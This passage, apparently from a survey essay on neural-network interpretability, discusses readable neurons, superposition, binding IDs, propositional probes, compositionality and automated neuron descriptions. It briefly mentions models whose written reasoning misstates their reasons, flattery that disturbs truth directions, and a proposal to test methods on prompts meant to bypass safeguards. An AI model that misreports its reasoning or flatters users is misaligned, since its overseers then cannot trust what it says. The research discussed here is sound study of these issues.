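The 1990 argument relied heavily on a small network with no readable parts. It now seems that a network can spread a fact over many parts and still have parts that a person can read. This weakens the argument but doesn't establish propositional modularity, which also requires that a model be able to gain or lose beliefs individually. A neuron for Seattle is presumably involved in representing many facts about Seattle, so switching it off could disrupt them all. A collection of related concepts also doesn't amount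 to the proposition that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

Shone and Dunlap also report that a model recalls a fact through several paths, which complicates the question about Inspector Clouseau. If either of two paths is enough to produce the answer, switching one off doesn't change the answer, even if the model was using that path. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and cites cases in which other parts of a network compensate for a disabled part. Stich raised the same objection to Clark's test of whether someone would have acted differently without a given belief.

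### A crowded residual stream

Even if neurons are readable, the residual stream may be in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is much more necessary in the residual stream and superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

Some arithmetic supports the first point. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so about 459,000 neurons add their vectors to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Readable neurons would mean that the stream carries more features than it has dimensions, unless more than a hundred neurons share each concept on average. So Cammarata could be right about neurons even if the activations researchers usually probe are sums of many features. An interpreter could record which neurons fired instead of untangling the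 sum, but later layers receive only the sum.

Crowding can also make a model's weights misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study useless or even harmful links that exist between features only because all features pass through the same narrow stream. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that many links between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the linked features never occurred together. Someone who looked only at the weights might mistake such a link for something the model had learned.

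### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A readable label may describe patterns in the text rather than anything a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on the activations of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and of copies with randomised weights. Another language model, with 70 billion parameters, described 100 entries from each SAE and then used each description to judge which tokens activated the entry. In many settings, it scored about as well on the random models as on the trained ones. Its scores were close to chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it occurred.

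That control suggests an explanation. A random network still gives each word a consistent starting vector, so an SAE can find an entry that is active only at "nurse", and "the word 'nurse'" describes it accurately. The entry carries information about the text, but the network has not learned to use that information, so the entry would not represent nurses on a functional theory of content or by Harding's tests.

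In the same experiment, most entries in random models responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while entries in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. An entry that responded to "nurse", "enfermera" and a description of a ward round would be hard to find in a random network. Earlier researchers had used SAEs to tell trained networks from random ones, in one-layer language models and in models that play chess. Heap and colleagues also found a gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models, though it was narrower in larger ones. Their results show that a high average score is poor evidence of learned features, but not that trained models lack them.

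*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis methods found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends that researchers repeat every analysis on a randomised version of the network. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller.

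### The charge of reification

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, accuse interpretability researchers of reification, treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. They compare interpretability to early IQ research, drawing on the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's criticism of that research. Psychologists used factor analysis to summarise many correlated test results with a few new variables, called factors, and took the main factor to be a real thing called intelligence. But factor analysis will produce a factor from any set of measurements, even of oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers, and researchers can then invent a story about what it means. Weatherby and colleagues add that AI laboratories don't agree on what internal representations are or how to find them.

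SAEs are vulnerable to this charge, because they produce a dictionary even for a random network. The best reply is that researchers can intervene on parts of a network, whereas early psychologists couldn't raise one person's general intelligence and leave everything else alone. Nanda and colleagues changed single squares in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, which would be very unlikely to work if that representation were a mere artefact of their analysis. Other steering results, such as those for truth directions, are less specific, so an effect in the expected direction isn't enough to justify a label.

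Part of this criticism doesn't apply to neurons, because they are units of the model itself rather than products of a second network. But the claim that a neuron stands for a name, or for one thing rather than two, is still an interpretation. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests asking whether such an interpretation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The post proposes trying Goodfire's methods on harder texts, including gibberish, prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and random patterns that the model must learn from the prompt.

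## From concepts to propositions: binding inside language models, 2023 to 2026

Chalmers points out that a list of active concepts such as *kill* and *humans* does not distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". Adding *don't* to the list wouldn't help much, because "Kill the program but don't alarm the humans" contains the same three concepts. Even a complete proposition may not be enough, since a model that represents that banks often refuse loans to members of some group might believe this happens or might have it as a goal.

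Chalmers therefore proposes *thought logging*. A thought logger would take the computational facts about an AI system, such as its weights and activations, and list the system's attitudes to propositions over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. The proposition that the queen moves to f8 appears first as part of a judgement and then as a goal. The log can't list every attitude, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or only those that match a query. He uses "attitude" in a generalised sense, and researchers might eventually replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories.

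Chalmers finds that existing methods fall well short of this. Causal tracing works on one preselected fact at a time, and the facts it finds can depend on wording. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. Ordinary probes require a researcher to choose a proposition in advance and to know when it is true. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody was looking for, but rarely combine them into propositions. Some of their entries may not be concepts at all. An entry for sycophancy could be active because the model is flattering someone, not because it represents flattery. Models that reason in writing produce whole sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities, but these often misstate some of the reasons for an answer and omit others. Chalmers points to research on binding as a way to get from concepts to propositions.

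### Tags that link names to jobs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts about where people live, such as one that places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. They found that models do this by adding matching tags to the activations, which they call binding IDs. For Greg and Laura, the activations would be roughly

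$$h_{\text{Greg}}=\text{Greg}+n_1,\quad h_{\text{nurse}}=\text{nurse}+j_1,\quad h_{\text{Laura}}=\text{Laura}+n_2,\quad h_{\text{physicist}}=\text{physicist}+j_2$$

The vectors $n_1$ and $j_1$ tag a name and a job as belonging to the first pair, and $n_2$ and $j_2$ do the same for the second. To output Greg's job, the model selects the job whose tag matches Greg's. The vector at "Greg" can't contain "nurse", because that word comes later, but it can contain a tag that will match the one at "nurse".

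Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the tags without changing the words. They averaged the difference between the second and first attributes' activations over 500 texts, so that the effects of particular words cancelled out, leaving approximately $j_2-j_1$. They then added this difference to the first attribute's activation and subtracted it from the second's. LLaMA 30B's accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now paired each person with the other's country. Swapping the names' tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets of tags restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

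The tags also work across different kinds of text. In a version of the task with three people and three countries, tags taken from texts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. Larger models used tags more reliably than smaller ones. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which a model used a different binding mechanism.

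The tags form a continuous range, unlike the names in a database. Vectors between or beyond the usual tags can also serve as tags, and the model confuses pairs whose tags are too close together.

### How a probe outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse)

Feng and colleagues used these tags to build propositional probes for Tulu-2-13b, a model with 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. Each of their texts describes two people and gives each person a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The probes recover these six facts in three steps.

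1. It searches the activations for known words. For every name, country, occupation and food, it has a direction, obtained by averaging activations. At each token it compares the activation from layer 20 with these directions, and reports the closest match in each category if the match is strong enough. For Greg and Laura, this step gives two names and two jobs.

2. It measures how well the tags match. For this it uses only a small part of the activation, a *binding subspace* of 50 dimensions. To find this subspace, the researchers moved the tags for the two people to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who went with what. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to an attribute, would make the model answer correctly again.

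3. It assigns each attribute to the name with the most similar tag. If "nurse" matches "Greg" better than "Laura", the probe outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

The probe reads "Greg", "nurse" and the link between them from the activations, but the researchers supply the relation "WorksAs". In their texts, the only relation between a person and an occupation is that the person works in it, so the probe can assign the relation from the category of the word. Given "Greg is not a nurse" or "Greg married a nurse", it might well output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) too. It can distinguish Greg's job from Laura's, but it was not designed to distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans".

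Feng and colleagues trained the probe on simple templates, then tested it on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. They compared the probe's output with the model's answers to direct questions. The overlap score in the table is the number of propositions that appear in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if the probe swaps the two jobs but gets the other four facts right, it scores 4/8, or 0.5. The figures in brackets are the share of texts for which all six facts were right.

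| Text | Propositional probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 (97%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| Short stories | 0.90 (55%) | 0.98 (93%) |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 (26%) | 0.78 (40%) |
| Short stories after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.90 (55%) | 0.48 (4%) |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0.68 (9%) | 0.00 (0%) |

When the researchers replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap score on the templates fell to 0.33, about what the probe would score by finding all the words and guessing who each belongs to, since three right answers out of six give 3/9. The probe therefore relies on the tags to turn concepts into propositions. Many of the errors on Spanish stories came from the first step, where the food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of texts.

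In the last two rows, the model's answers contradicted the text while its activations still contained the correct facts, so an interpreter who relied on the answers would have been wrong about the content. But a program that simply read the words and their order from the text would also have been unaffected by the instruction to answer the opposite. The main evidence that the probe reads the model's own representation comes from the swaps, which show that the model uses the binding subspace when it answers.

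In a third test, the texts gave the genders and occupations of two people, and some went against stereotype. Both the probe and the model's answers were less accurate on those texts, though the probe was much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects the binding itself as well as the model's answers. If so, an activation can misrepresent who has which job, and many theories of content require that such errors be possible.

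### Longer lists and changing facts

The probe has only 14 to 60 possible values in each category, and every text has the same kinds of facts. With three people, swapping tags still worked, but even in this simple setting the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

For longer lists, models seem to rely on more than tags. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Suppose a list says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token of the question with one from another text, in which Ann came second on the list, loved pie and was the subject of the question. If the inserted activation means "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann",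 the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to the answer, it should be "pie".

The models gave all three answers. In lists of 20 groups, each with three linked items, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the small Gemma model's answers. Many of its other answers there were items near the right position. A formula that combines the three mechanisms agreed 95% with the models' next-word probabilities. So the state that retrieves a fact is sometimes closer in content to "the second one" than to any proposition about Ann.

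Facts that change during a text are harder still. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts describing objects in seven boxes and operations that changed the boxes' contents. Probing Llama-3.1-70B showed that the residual stream at the final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. The model may instead compute what is in a box when a question requires it. If so, a sentence that correctly describes all the boxes would overstate what any single activation represents.

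### Who did what to whom

Tags solve the two-clause problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised, because they keep Greg and his job apart from Laura and hers. But a tag that marks a pair doesn't settle who loves whom in "John loves Mary", because both names belong to the same pair. The model must also represent roles to do that.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with two variants. "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same meaning in a different form, while "The author saved the lawyer" has the same form but reverses the roles. People rated the pair with the same meaning as more similar, but in all four models tested (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the activations were more similar for the pair with reversed roles. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters,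 and all were trained only to predict words.

This shows that grammar influences the overall pattern more than roles do. The roles could still be present, since a role might occupy only a few of the 4,096 dimensions and still have a large effect on what the model does. Denning and colleagues looked for such dimensions with a second set of sentences, in twelve grammatical forms, about a man giving milk to a woman or a woman giving milk to a man. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the difference between two activations whether the sentences had the same giver. It was usually less than 60% accurate, where chance is 50%.

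That classifier could have failed even if the activations represented roles perfectly. Suppose the activations' value along one direction is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. If two sentences have the same giver, the difference between their values is 0. If they don't, it is 2 or −2, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier can't separate 0 from both 2 and −2. A probe trained to classify whether the man is the giver in each sentence would have been a better test.

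The researchers had more success with BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. A classifier using the best head could tell with 79% accuracy whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient. In most of the grammatical forms, that head's attention from the verb was stronger to the giver than to the recipient. The link between an action and its agent may therefore be partly in how the model moves information between vectors, not only in the vectors themselves. Someone who reads only the activations at the last full stop could miss it.

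### Propositions inside propositions

Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of structure was a representation of "A and B" that has A as a part. Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026), in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, used truth directions to look for something similar. They could decode the truth value of each half of a conjunction independently of the truth value of the whole, and intervening on one half changed the truth value of the whole. In "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist", for example, making the model treat the first half as false should make it treat the whole sentence as false.

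This is better evidence of structure than a probe for the whole conjunction would be, because one part of the conjunction has its own effect. But a truth value specifies much less than a proposition does, since countless different sentences share it.

A simple example also shows why researchers should look for the parts first. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, and the second is 1 for Italians and 0 for everyone else. A linear probe can read either property exactly, but no linear probe can give 1 for Italian nurses and 0 for everyone else. To give 0 for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must ignore both numbers, and then it gives 0 for (1, 1) too. We can still find out whether Greg is an Italian nurse by reading the two properties separately and combining the answers. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*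 (2026) proves more generally that if every basic predicate has an exact linear readout, we can compute the truth of every sentence built from them with words like "and" and "not", although a compound predicate may have no such readout of its own.

### Systematic behaviour

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, whereas most later tests measure behaviour. A model's behaviour may not reflect its representations. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, found that models can have compositional representations of phrases without reliably succeeding at tasks that depend on them.

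Language models are uneven at combining what they know. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, confirmed that models may know two facts and still fail to put them together. A model might know who wrote a novel and where that writer was born, but give the wrong answer when asked where the novel's author was born. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) conclude from a task about personal relations that models can work out compositionally whom a phrase refers to, but that this is not their "native strength". Woydt, Willig and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, deny that neural networks have achieved human-like systematic compositionality. They warn in particular against unsupported claims about meta-learning, in which a network learns from many tasks how to adapt to new ones.

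These failures mostly involve combining steps. None of them is a case of a model understanding "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks without constituents would allow. But they do suggest that reusable parts are not enough for reliable reasoning.

### Classical constituents, tensor products or neither?

There is a good case for calling the tagged activations classical constituents. The vectors for "Greg" and "nurse" are at separate positions, and both are present whenever the model has read the sentence. The component for "nurse" stays much the same whichever tag it has, as role-filler independence requires. The same lookup works for different names and attributes. As *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes, classical architectures have variable binding built in and standard networks do not, so these models must have learned it from data.

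But tags can be more or less alike, whereas two classical symbols are either the same or different. When models make mistakes in long lists, they tend to pick an item next to the right one, which looks more like the interference that Smolensky predicted for overlapping roles. There is also no single representation that contains Greg, being a nurse and the relation between them, as the formula WorksAs(Greg, nurse) does.

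The tags are not tensor products in the strict sense either, because the model adds them to the words and does not multiply. If we added all four activations for Greg and Laura together, we would get

$$\text{Greg}+\text{nurse}+\text{Laura}+\text{physicist}+n_1+j_1+n_2+j_2$$

and we would get exactly the same sum if Greg were the physicist. Adding tags works only because the transformer keeps the four vectors apart. Smolensky needed multiplication because he wanted one pattern to hold the whole structure.

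The best description is probably a mixture, with separate parts as in a classical system and graded links as in Smolensky's. Fodor and Pylyshyn could call it an implementation of a language of thought. That would be reasonable by their 1988 conditions for short lists of pairs, but the evidence doesn't yet extend to arbitrary relations or nested clauses. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière instead argues that networks can learn systematic behaviour from data by a non-classical kind of composition, so classical models are not the only route to it. The experiments on tags support that conclusion, at least for the simple facts they cover.

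### Is a proposition the natural unit?

The strongest reason to think that models themselves represent propositions is that experimenters can change one fact without changing the others. Replacing the activation for France with one for another country changes the model's answer about where Alice lives but not about where Bob lives. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that models gather information about a whole group at its last word. The vector at "nurse" may therefore represent both Greg and his job, and so most of the proposition.

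Chalmers adds a reason for describing models in terms of propositions that doesn't depend on how they store facts. Propositions help explain why a model acted and what different systems with the same goal have in common. We could in principle predict everything a model does from its arithmetic, but that wouldn't tell us either of these things. Chalmers doesn't think a model needs a language of thought to be described this way, and accepts that other kinds of explanation may predict behaviour better.

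However, the propositions in these experiments depend heavily on the experimenters, who chose the categories, supplied the relations and wrote texts that consist of simple facts. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari et al., 2026) offers evidence that models don't naturally work in such units. Pooling the activations of the words in each grammatical constituent substantially reduced performance, especially in early and middle layers, and larger models were more sensitive. Pooling should have done little harm if the models had already combined those words into one meaning. The paper describes composition in these models as "fragmented rather than localised", and suggests that training encourages models to put off combining information. But pooling could also destroy details that a model needs for other purposes, so the drop doesn't prove that no combined meaning was present.

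Propositions might still be convenient units for us, as kilograms are, which is what Matthews suggested for beliefs. "Greg is a nurse" would then correctly describe what a set of activations lets the model answer, without naming any one thing that the model stores or processes. This seems to fit the evidence on long lists and changing facts better than the view that the model stores a list of propositions. That stronger view is plausible when there are only two people with one job each.

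### Belief, goal and supposition

Much less is known about how a model marks its attitude to a proposition. Chalmers notes that causal tracing and probing currently apply only to belief-like states. Causal tracing could perhaps cover other attitudes if researchers used output sentences that express goals or probabilities, but he sees no obvious way to extend probing. Some sparse autoencoder entries might mark attitudes such as uncertainty, and something like a binding tag might attach them to particular propositions, but this is only a suggestion so far.

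The instruction "Always answer the opposite" changed the model's answers but hardly affected the propositional probe's results, which suggests that the content and what the model does with it are at least partly separate. Truth directions may mark which propositions the model accepts, although role-play and flattery interfere with them.

Feng and colleagues' texts present everything as fact, so they can't show how a model distinguishes a fact from a supposition or a goal. An experimenter could compare "Greg is a nurse", "Suppose that Greg is a nurse" and "Make sure that Greg becomes a nurse". If the same tags link Greg to "nurse" in all three, the model must represent the attitude somewhere else. The experimenter could then look for a difference in the activations that also appears with other propositions, and swap it between texts without changing who has which job. If the model then treated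 a supposition about Greg as a fact, or a fact as a goal, a thought logger could record the attitude separately from the proposition.

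## One-line descriptions of neurons and features, 2021 to 2026

A large model has far more neurons and sparse autoencoder features than people could label by hand, so researchers now mostly have language models write the labels. They run the large model on many texts and collect the ones that activate a neuron most. A second model, the explainer, reads these texts and describes what they have in common. A third, the simulator, reads only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on other texts. Researchers score the description by how closely these predictions match the neuron's real activity.

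A one-line description of a neuron covers when the neuron is active, which is evidence about its content but not the content itself. Similarly, even if we knew exactly when a frog snaps, we still wouldn't know whether its visual state represents flies or small, dark, moving things.

### Right about the strongest cases

Suppose a neuron has the activations below and is inactive on all other words. An explainer given only the words with the strongest activations, "nurse" and "midwife", might output "words for medical staff".

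| Word | Activation | Prediction from the description |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 10 | 10 |
| midwife | 8 | 10 |
| ward | 2 | 0 |
| bandage | 2 | 0 |
| ambulance | 2 | 0 |
| doctor | 0 | 10 |

If we test the description on three cases of "nurse", two of "midwife" and five unrelated words, its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the real activations, where 1 is perfect. If we test it on the six words in the table and four unrelated ones, the correlation falls to 0.68.

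We can also count its errors. The neuron fires on two of the three words that the description covers, so its precision is 2/3. The description covers two of the five words on which the neuron fires, so its recall is 2/5. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac23\times\frac25}{\frac23+\frac25}=0.5$$

The first test missed these errors because it included none of the words that would reveal them.

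### A pattern that changes with the dataset

The pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron can depend on which dataset researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, searched about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were about events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

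Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were those with the strongest activations or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random samples, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to lie close together and resemble one another. Each dataset occupies a different region of the activation space, so these sentences can share a different pattern in each dataset. The paper's "neurons" were single numbers in the final layer's vectors rather than units inside an MLP, so the result may apply less to MLP neurons. It still shows that a clear pattern in a unit's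 top ten texts is weak evidence that the unit stands for anything.

### Every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and to score each description by simulating the neuron's activations from it. GPT-4 based each description on texts from among the 20, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 but that the "vast majority" scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when more capable models wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on how the neuron responded to them.

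The researchers also searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to describe. These directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could evidently describe some directions well, but this doesn't show that the model being studied uses them, since the search selected them for being easy to describe.

### False positives, false negatives and causes

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fit each description and put them into sentences. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

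The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, responded in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not in one that began with "Thursday".

A description can score high and still be imprecise because the original test used only five of the texts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", five random texts will include one about 0.5% of the time, so the test will almost never reveal the error.

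They also tested whether the described neurons affect the model's answers. If some neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. Huang's team ran similar swaps with tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Neurons chosen by their descriptions usually had about as much effect as random ones, though those for numbers had somewhat more. Neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect. This suggests the descriptions were partly at fault, because the same layers contained more relevant neurons. But they found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that single neurons were also too small a unit.

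Huang and colleagues also object that English is vague. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. They suggest that a programming language might work better. But some of this vagueness is easy to remove in ordinary English. "Strongly active on 'nurse' and 'midwife', and weakly on 'ward', 'bandage' and 'ambulance'" describes the neuron in the table much better.

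### Descriptions for millions of features

Researchers next applied the method to the features of sparse autoencoders. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showed an explainer model 40 short texts for each feature and introduced cheaper tests of the resulting descriptions. In two of these tests, a judge model reads the description. In *detection*, it then decides whether a whole text activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees a text with some words marked and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, estimated that describing 1.5 million features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

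Descriptions based only on the texts with the strongest activations were specific but often failed for weaker activations. Descriptions based on texts from the whole range of activations covered more cases, but some were too broad to be useful. Autoencoder features scored significantly higher than neurons. Replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the explainer made little difference, and both did about as well as a person.

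Paulo and colleagues also found entries that are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. One makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. On average, entries that scored worse on fuzzing had effects that were slightly easier to describe. A low score based on inputs may therefore mean only that the explanation covered what activates the unit when its effects were easier to describe, as with the neuron that adds "John".

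High scores can be misleading too. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. In 91% of the activating texts, the word with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle word was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 98%, compared with 84% for the language models that had judged the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and the 98% fell to 88% under a different assumption about where they were. In OpenAI's tests, the texts with the strongest activations came first. Predicting activity throughout the first five texts gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

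The descriptions were still informative. In the few fuzzing cases where the middle-word rule gave the wrong answer, the judges rarely made the same mistake. Chen also tested one simulator on ordinary text cut at random points. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. However, a score is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that ignores the description could score.

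### Describing a neuron by its role

The Goodfire study by Tigges and colleagues, published in November 2026, describes neurons by what they do within circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a computation. AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write its description. This approach is closer to theories on which content depends partly on use, since a neuron may do the same job in two texts that look unrelated.

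The study tests the descriptions in four ways.

- **Detection.** A judge model reads a description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage. It is right 95% of the time when the alternatives are random text.
- **Mode classification.** This test concerns which of a neuron's modes, or groups of related functions, is at work.
- **Simulation.** Switching off a neuron damages the model's predictions. Replacing its strong activations with ones predicted from the description repairs 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
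- **Input synthesis.** A model uses the description to write text that should activate the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most informative of these results because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Detection against random text is easier. In the worked example, "words for medical staff" would do well because random passages seldom mention doctors. Input synthesis also favours the strongest cases, and a description can help someone write text that activates the neuron very strongly while missing most of what normally activates it.

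Goodfire's choice of a mixture-of-experts model may also help. inneratom-ai found that in two such models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which assigns tokens to groups of neurons. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, but expected its router to depend less on the token's identity.

### Why descriptions fail

A description may be bad because the explainer is weak, the unit is badly chosen, or no short sentence fits. We can test the first possibility by changing the explainer while keeping the unit the same. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to revise a description based on the neuron's activations, and the resulting descriptions predict activity better than ones written in a single pass. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), descriptions from a specially trained explainer helped people distinguish texts that activate a feature from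 similar texts that don't.

Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that seemed to have unrelated functions but was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The explainer missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. This may also explain why switching the explainer from Llama to Claude made little difference for Paulo's team. Both models saw the same kind of examples, so the more capable one still couldn't find patterns in text it wasn't shown.

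We can test whether the unit is at fault by keeping the same explainer and changing the unit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a network in which only a few neurons can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of its neurons from the texts that activated them most strongly, then used the descriptions to classify new texts as activating or not. It was right 86.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is 43% better than its score on an ordinary network with similar prediction error, which implies a score of about 61% there. Since the explainer was the same, the difference probably came from the neurons.

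Splitting a neuron can also help. *DUNE* (2026) divides neurons in a Gemma model into subunits. One neuron responded to both web page styling code and conversational prose, while its subunits responded to more specific patterns. Another neuron scored 0.93 before it was split, even though it responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single function.

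Scoring a unit without any description helps to separate these possibilities. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, propose this because the usual scores confuse the quality of the explainer with the interpretability of the unit. For example, we could show a judge several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. If judges can do this but no explainer can state the pattern, the unit probably has a pattern that is hard to put into words. If longer descriptions kept improving while short ones did not, that would be evidence that no short sentence fits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let their model write a whole paragraph, though about an entire activation rather than one unit.

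A unit could represent a concept that people don't have, as OpenAI mentions, and such a concept would be harder to recognise. Judges would probably fail the odd-one-out test for that unit, just as they would for a meaningless mixture. To tell the two apart, we would have to check whether later parts of the model use the unit's activity as a single signal, which is a reason to study circuits.

The newer results suggest that weak explainers caused much of the problem, at least for strong activations. In the 2023 work, scores fell sharply as the model under study got larger, yet Goodfire's agents did well on a model much larger than GPT-2 XL. The two models also differ in design and training, which weakens the comparison. A better test would have the agents describe GPT-2 XL's neurons and then repeat Huang's tests for false positives and causal effects.

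There is more reason to doubt that a short sentence fits the whole range of a unit's activity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen sparse autoencoder units, but only 26% passed a test on new data, and the rules usually described only the core of what activated a unit. Cammarata's Titanic neuron likewise responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so "the Titanic" is a good but inexact description of it. How much this matters depends on whether the model uses the weak activations. In Goodfire's model, removing most weak activations did little harm, so many of the cases that a short description gets wrong may have little effect on what the model writes.

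## Turning a whole activation into a paragraph, 2024 to 2026

A verbaliser describes a single activation at whatever length is necessary, whereas a one-line label describes one neuron or feature across many texts. Verbalisers are therefore more relevant to whether a sentence can express an activation's content, since that content may depend on many features at once.

The simplest method, Patchscopes (2024), requires no training. It takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into another, in place of a word that the prompt asks the model to describe. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt instead trained a model to answer questions about activations. They needed activations for which they already knew some answers, so they took them from conversations in which an earlier instruction determined what the model would do. For example, if a user has asked for a logical paradox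 about quantum mechanics, the activations that follow should contain something about paradoxes. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained similar models on a wider range of tasks. These oracles could recover biographical facts that a model had learned in extra training but that did not appear in the text it was reading.

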